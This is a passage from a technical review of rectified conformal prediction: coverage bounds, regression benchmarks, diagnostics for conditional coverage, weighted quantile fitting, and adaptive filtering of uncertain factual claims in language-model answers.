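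Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, analyze scores of the same form as RCP's subtraction. They take this form from the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès. Their general bound has separate terms for errors in estimating the score, errors in calibration and remaining differences in the quantile between inputs. When examples are weighted equally, the calibration term is also of order n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor.

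### From pinball loss to coverage

Both new bounds depend on ε, which a user cannot observe. A further theorem connects it to the loss that the quantile regression minimizes. Let ℓ_x(t) be the expected pinball loss at input x for a proposed quantile t, and let τ*(x) be the true quantile. In the revised version,

|ε(x)| ≤ √(2D_x·[ℓ_x(τ̂(x)) − ℓ_x(τ*(x))]),

where D_x is the largest value of the score's density at x. The difference in brackets is the excess loss, the amount by which the estimate does worse than the true quantile.

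The proof uses the slope of ℓ_x, which at t is P(V ≤ t | X = x) − (1−α). This slope is ε(x) at the estimated quantile and zero at the true quantile, and it changes by at most D_x per unit of t. The loss at the estimated quantile therefore exceeds its minimum by at least ε(x)²/(2D_x), and rearranging gives the bound. In the hard half of the example, the estimate of 4.0 has an excess loss of about 0.036 and D_x is 0.27, so the bound on |ε| is 0.14, compared with the true value of 0.082.

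The 2025 version omitted D_x from the bound, but the bound cannot hold in general without it. Measuring the score in kilometers instead of meters divides the loss by 1,000 but leaves coverage unchanged, so a bound without D_x would depend on the choice of units.

The excess loss is also unknown, since computing it requires the true quantile. But the minimum expected pinball loss is the same for every estimator, so the estimator with the lower expected loss also has the lower average excess. Average pinball loss on held-out data is therefore a reasonable way to choose between candidates for τ̂.

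For local quantile regression, Plassier and colleagues prove that conditional coverage converges to the target as both parts of the calibration data grow. They assume that the distribution of the score changes smoothly with x. The bandwidth h must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that m·h^d goes to infinity, where d is the number of input variables. The condition on m·h^d is hard to meet when d is large. If 1,024 examples are spread evenly over a cube, a window covering a fifth of the range of each variable contains on average about 205 examples when d is 1, but only about a third of an example when d is 5.

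## How rectified scores perform on regression data and language models

According to the theory, RCP's conditional coverage depends on the quantile estimate. Plassier and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data, where they knew the true quantile. The data had one input x between 0 and 1 and a normally distributed output with standard deviation x², so outputs were hardest to predict for inputs near 1. They replaced a growing share of the true 90% quantile with random noise. With no noise, coverage in the worst tenth of inputs was 90%. It fell to 84% when noise made up a third of the estimate, to 75% at two thirds and to 59% when the estimate was all noise, though marginal coverage held throughout.

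Without rectification, a single threshold for all inputs would cover about 66% of the hardest tenth in this example. Rectifying with an estimate that is two thirds noise still does better than this, but rectifying with pure noise does worse.

### Regression with several outputs

The main experiments used 12 public datasets with 2 to 16 outputs and a coverage target of 90%. Each method got 2,048 calibration examples. RCP had to use half of them to fit the quantile with a small neural network, while the unrectified methods used all of them to set the threshold. Plassier and colleagues rectified three scores: the largest error over the coordinates of a mean prediction, the PCP distance to the nearest sampled output, and the negative logarithm of a density estimated by a Gaussian mixture network.

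With PCP scores, rectification raised worst-slab coverage on all 12 datasets, from 0.784 to 0.876 on average. With density scores, it raised coverage on all but one dataset, and the average rose from 0.793 to 0.878. The cross-validated version, which fits the quantile on the training data, did slightly better on average (0.889 and 0.882). The table shows the PCP results for four of the datasets.

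| Dataset (outputs) | Worst-slab coverage, PCP | With RCP | With RCP, cross-validated | Median volume, PCP | With RCP | Mean volume, PCP | With RCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households (4) | 0.825 | 0.905 | 0.899 | 67.4 | 56.5 | 88.3 | 133 |
| River flow, rf1 (8) | 0.731 | 0.830 | 0.877 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.027 | 0.190 |
| Supply chain, scm1d (16) | 0.758 | 0.882 | 0.895 | 116 | 2.05 | 19,200 | 130 million |
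| Medical survey, meps_19 (2) | 0.762 | 0.875 | 0.867 | 3.85 | 0.754 | 90.0 | 32,700 |

As with CP², a typical set shrinks while the sets at uncertain inputs grow, and the mean volume rises on every dataset. The most extreme case is the medical survey with the largest-error score, whose sets are boxes. Their median area fell from 5.6 to 2.5, but their mean area rose from 5.6 to about 3.6 × 10²². The dataset has only two outputs, so the number of dimensions cannot explain this increase. The quantile network presumably returned extremely large values at a few inputs. The marginal guarantee does not prevent this, because a set that is far too large still counts as covering the true output.

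The median set volume does not always fall either. On the river data with density scores, it rose from 0.0006 to 33, which in eight dimensions means sets about four times as long in each direction. Worst-slab coverage on the same data rose from 0.715 to 0.863.

Transforming positive scores by division or by subtraction gave about the same results. The neural network estimated the quantile slightly better than local quantile regression on most datasets, although the convergence theorem covers only the local method.

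Conformalized quantile regression, extended to several outputs, matched the conditional coverage of RCP with density scores. Its sets were larger because they are boxes, whereas density regions can take any shape. In another experiment, Plassier and colleagues added RCP to a very poor model, one that predicts the same normal distribution at every input. Both conditional coverage and set size improved, so rectification alone can make up for much of the model's failure to adapt to the input.

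The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès also came close to the target. With PCP scores, its average worst-slab coverage was 0.884 on the ten datasets where it found a solution, compared with 0.872 for RCP. The main difference was running time. On the taxi data with PCP scores, RCP took 1.2 seconds, its cross-validated version took 14 minutes, and the method of Gibbs and colleagues took almost 22 hours. Plassier and colleagues describe that method as 200 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary RCP, but by the times they list, it was about 1,400 to 280,000 times slower.

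### Is worst-slab coverage a fair test?

Most of this evidence uses worst-slab coverage, a measure on which even perfect prediction sets fall short of the target by chance. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, argue that this bias is serious when there is little test data. The bias grows with the number of input variables, because there are more directions in which to find a slab with low coverage by chance.

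They demonstrated this on data with eight input variables, only one of which affects the spread of the output. On 1,500 test examples, worst-slab coverage was 0.740 for ordinary split conformal prediction and 0.790 for intervals built from the true quantiles, which cover exactly 90% at every input. The measure therefore wrongly indicated a serious failure in the true-quantile intervals and barely distinguished them from the split conformal ones.

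Braun and colleagues propose treating the problem as classification. They label each test example as a hit or a miss and train a classifier to predict the label from the input. If coverage is 90% everywhere, the input carries no information about misses, and no classifier can beat the constant prediction of 90%. The excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) is the amount by which a classifier beats this constant prediction on examples held out from its training.

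The version they recommend uses only the side of the target on which the classifier places each input. Let s(x) be +1 if the classifier predicts coverage above 1−α at x and −1 if it predicts coverage below. Let Z be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The measure is the average of

s(X)·(Z − (1−α)).

If the classifier puts every input on the correct side, the expected value of the measure is the average absolute distance between conditional coverage and the target. In the earlier example, with coverage of 99.99% in the easy half and 80% in the hard half, that distance is 10 percentage points. Each input on the wrong side lowers the expected value, so a weak classifier can make the measure too low on average, but not too high. In the test with eight variables, the measure was 9.1 points for split conformal prediction, compared with a true value of 9.8, and −0.5 for the perfect intervals.

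The bias lowers the worst-slab coverage of every method, so it is unlikely to explain RCP's nine-point gain on the same datasets. But the coverage of rectified sets may be closer to 90% than the reported 88%, and that of ordinary conformal prediction may be higher than the reported 78%. Plassier and colleagues also measured coverage error over a partition of the input space and reached similar conclusions, but such measures can understate the error. In the test by Braun and colleagues, a cluster-based measure gave an error of 1.6 points for the bad sets and 1.4 for the perfect ones.

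Braun and colleagues included PCP and CP²-PCP in their benchmark, but not RCP, and their results are less favorable to CP² than the original experiments. On six datasets with a single output, the new measure was lower for CP²-PCP than for PCP on two and higher on four, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. In the two clearest cases, CP²-PCP had 2.0 points against 3.2 for PCP on housing data, but 4.6 against 3.1 on data about computer activity. The calibration sets were mostly smaller than the 2,000 examples in the CP² paper, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

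### Weighting the pinball loss

The best outside evidence for RCP comes from Chen and Li, who used it as a baseline on eight other datasets. They avoided the bias in worst-slab coverage by choosing the slab on a quarter of the test data and measuring its coverage on the rest. RCP raised worst-slab coverage from 65% to 84% for diamond prices and from 54% to 80% for the wear of ship turbines. They also computed the classifier-based measure, using logistic regression. By that measure, coverage was off by an average of 3.7 to 15.4 points with ordinary split conformal prediction and 1.6 to 5.7 points with RCP, depending on the dataset. RCP removed about half to three quarters of the error on each of the eight datasets. Logistic regression is a weak classifier, so the remaining errors may be larger than measured.

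Chen and Li contribute a better way to fit the quantile, based on the observation that equal errors in the quantile can change coverage by different amounts. In the two-group example, setting the threshold 0.1 too low reduces coverage by 2.2 points in the easy half but only 0.7 points in the hard half, because scores in the easy half are denser around the threshold.

Let f be the density of the score at the true quantile and e a small error in the estimate. Coverage is then off by about f·e, so its squared error is about f²e², while the excess pinball loss is about f·e²/2. In the example, f is three times as large in the easy half, so the same e makes the squared coverage error about nine times as large there but the excess pinball loss only about three times as large. Plain quantile regression therefore gives too little weight to inputs where the density is high. Multiplying the loss at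 each input by f corrects this by making the excess loss roughly proportional to the squared coverage error.

The density is unknown, but quantiles reveal it: where scores are dense, neighboring quantiles lie close together. For a 90% target, Chen and Li estimate the 88% and 92% quantiles along with the 90% quantile and use the weight

w(x) = 0.04 / (q₉₂(x) − q₈₈(x)).

They fit the three quantiles on 40% of the calibration data, use another 40% to refit the last layer for the middle quantile with the weighted loss, and apply RCP with subtraction on the remaining 20%. Because the weight becomes very large when the two outer estimates are nearly equal, they also test a stabilized version that caps the weights at five times their mean and averages the weighted loss with the unweighted loss.

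Only the stabilized version beat RCP on every dataset. It reduced the classifier-based error from 4.5 to 2.2 points on diamond prices and from 3.7 to 1.6 on the running time of graphics processors, but only from 2.1 to 1.8 on bike rentals. Worst-slab coverage rose by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Without stabilization, the classifier-based error was higher than RCP's on two of the eight datasets. Training the three quantiles together without the weights gave about the same results as RCP, so the gain comes from the weighting.

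### Filtering the claims of a language model

Panov's group has since applied the idea to factual errors in text. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) splits a long answer into separate factual claims and deletes the uncertain ones. Mohri and Hashimoto had done this in 2024 with a single cut-off for all prompts, but the new method adapts the cut-off to the prompt.

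1. Give each claim c an uncertainty score s(c), computed from the probabilities that the language model assigned to its words.
2. For each calibration prompt x, let V be the lowest uncertainty score among the false claims in the answer. Any cut-off below V leaves only true claims, so here a larger V is better.
3. On one part of the calibration prompts, fit a small neural network τ̂(x) that estimates the value that V exceeds with probability 1−α.
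4. On the other N prompts, compute V/τ̂(x) and let q be the ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉-th largest result.
5. For a new prompt, keep the claims with s(c) ≤ q·τ̂(x).

Suppose that an answer has four claims with uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and that the last two are false. Then V is 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.3 would keep only the two true claims. The method is RCP with division, except that it uses the lower end of the score's distribution. The network's input is an embedding of the prompt, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, compressed to 32 numbers.

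They collected 300 long answers on each of eight topics from each of three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used 30% of each model's 2,400 answers to fit the quantile, 40% to calibrate and 30% to test. The table shows how often all the retained claims were correct, averaged over 100 random splits, for a target of 80%. Unlike the adaptive method, the group-wise method requires the topic of each prompt, because it sets a separate cut-off for each topic.

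| Topic | Mistral, one cut-off | Mistral, adaptive | Mistral, group-wise | Gemma, one cut-off | Gemma, adaptive | Gemma, group-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.1% | 86.1% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| Biographies | 81.4% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| Artworks | 75.5% | 81.1% | 80.5% | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Books | 84.3% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 86.1% | 81.0% | 80.8% |
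| Cities | 79.3% | 79.9% | 80.0% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Movies | 83.6% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 80.1% | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Events | 78.0% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Average distance from 80% (points) | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A fourth method, by Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, also uses topic labels. It was conservative, with coverage above 80% on every topic and average distances of 1.6 and 2.1 points. At a target of 95%, the adaptive method reduced the distance for Mistral from 1.9 to 0.6 points.

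A single user would see less steady coverage than these averages. From split to split, coverage on a topic typically varied by five or six points with the adaptive method and by three to five with the single cut-off. Part of this variation comes from the test sets, which held only about 90 answers per topic. The test also provides little evidence about differences between prompts on the same topic. The eight topics form well-separated clusters in the embedding space, so the network could have achieved most of the gain by recognizing the topic.

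Rubashevskii and colleagues also applied the method to multiple-choice questions from 16 categories of MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Each prediction set is a list of answer options, and the score is one minus the probability the model gives the correct option. They calibrated on all categories together, for coverage targets between 50% and 80%. With both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the adaptive method came closest to the target in a larger share of cases than the single threshold did.

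For long answers, the formal guarantee is the usual marginal one. If the prompts are exchangeable, the claims retained in an answer are all correct with probability at least 1−α, on average over prompts. The probability can be lower for a particular prompt or topic.

"Correct" here means that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the claim as correct. The authors compared its labels with human judgments on 40 claims, five per topic on average, and found an F1 score of 0.898 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Most of the disagreements were true claims that GPT-4o had marked as false, which makes the filter stricter than necessary. But 40 claims are too few to estimate how often GPT-4o marks false claims as true, which would weaken the guarantee.

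The guarantee also sets no minimum on how many claims an answer keeps. An answer with no claims left counts as a success, because it contains nothing false. In the experiments, the adaptive method deleted between 79% and 92% of the claims, depending on the topic and model, which was about as many as the single cut-off deleted. It kept an average of 3.7 claims per answer for Mistral and 4.8 for Gemma. Most of the deleted claims were true, and the method removed 82% of Mistral's correct claims and 81% of Gemma's. The cut-off has to be very strict when the uncertainty score separates true claims from false ones only weakly, because a single false claim makes an answer fail.
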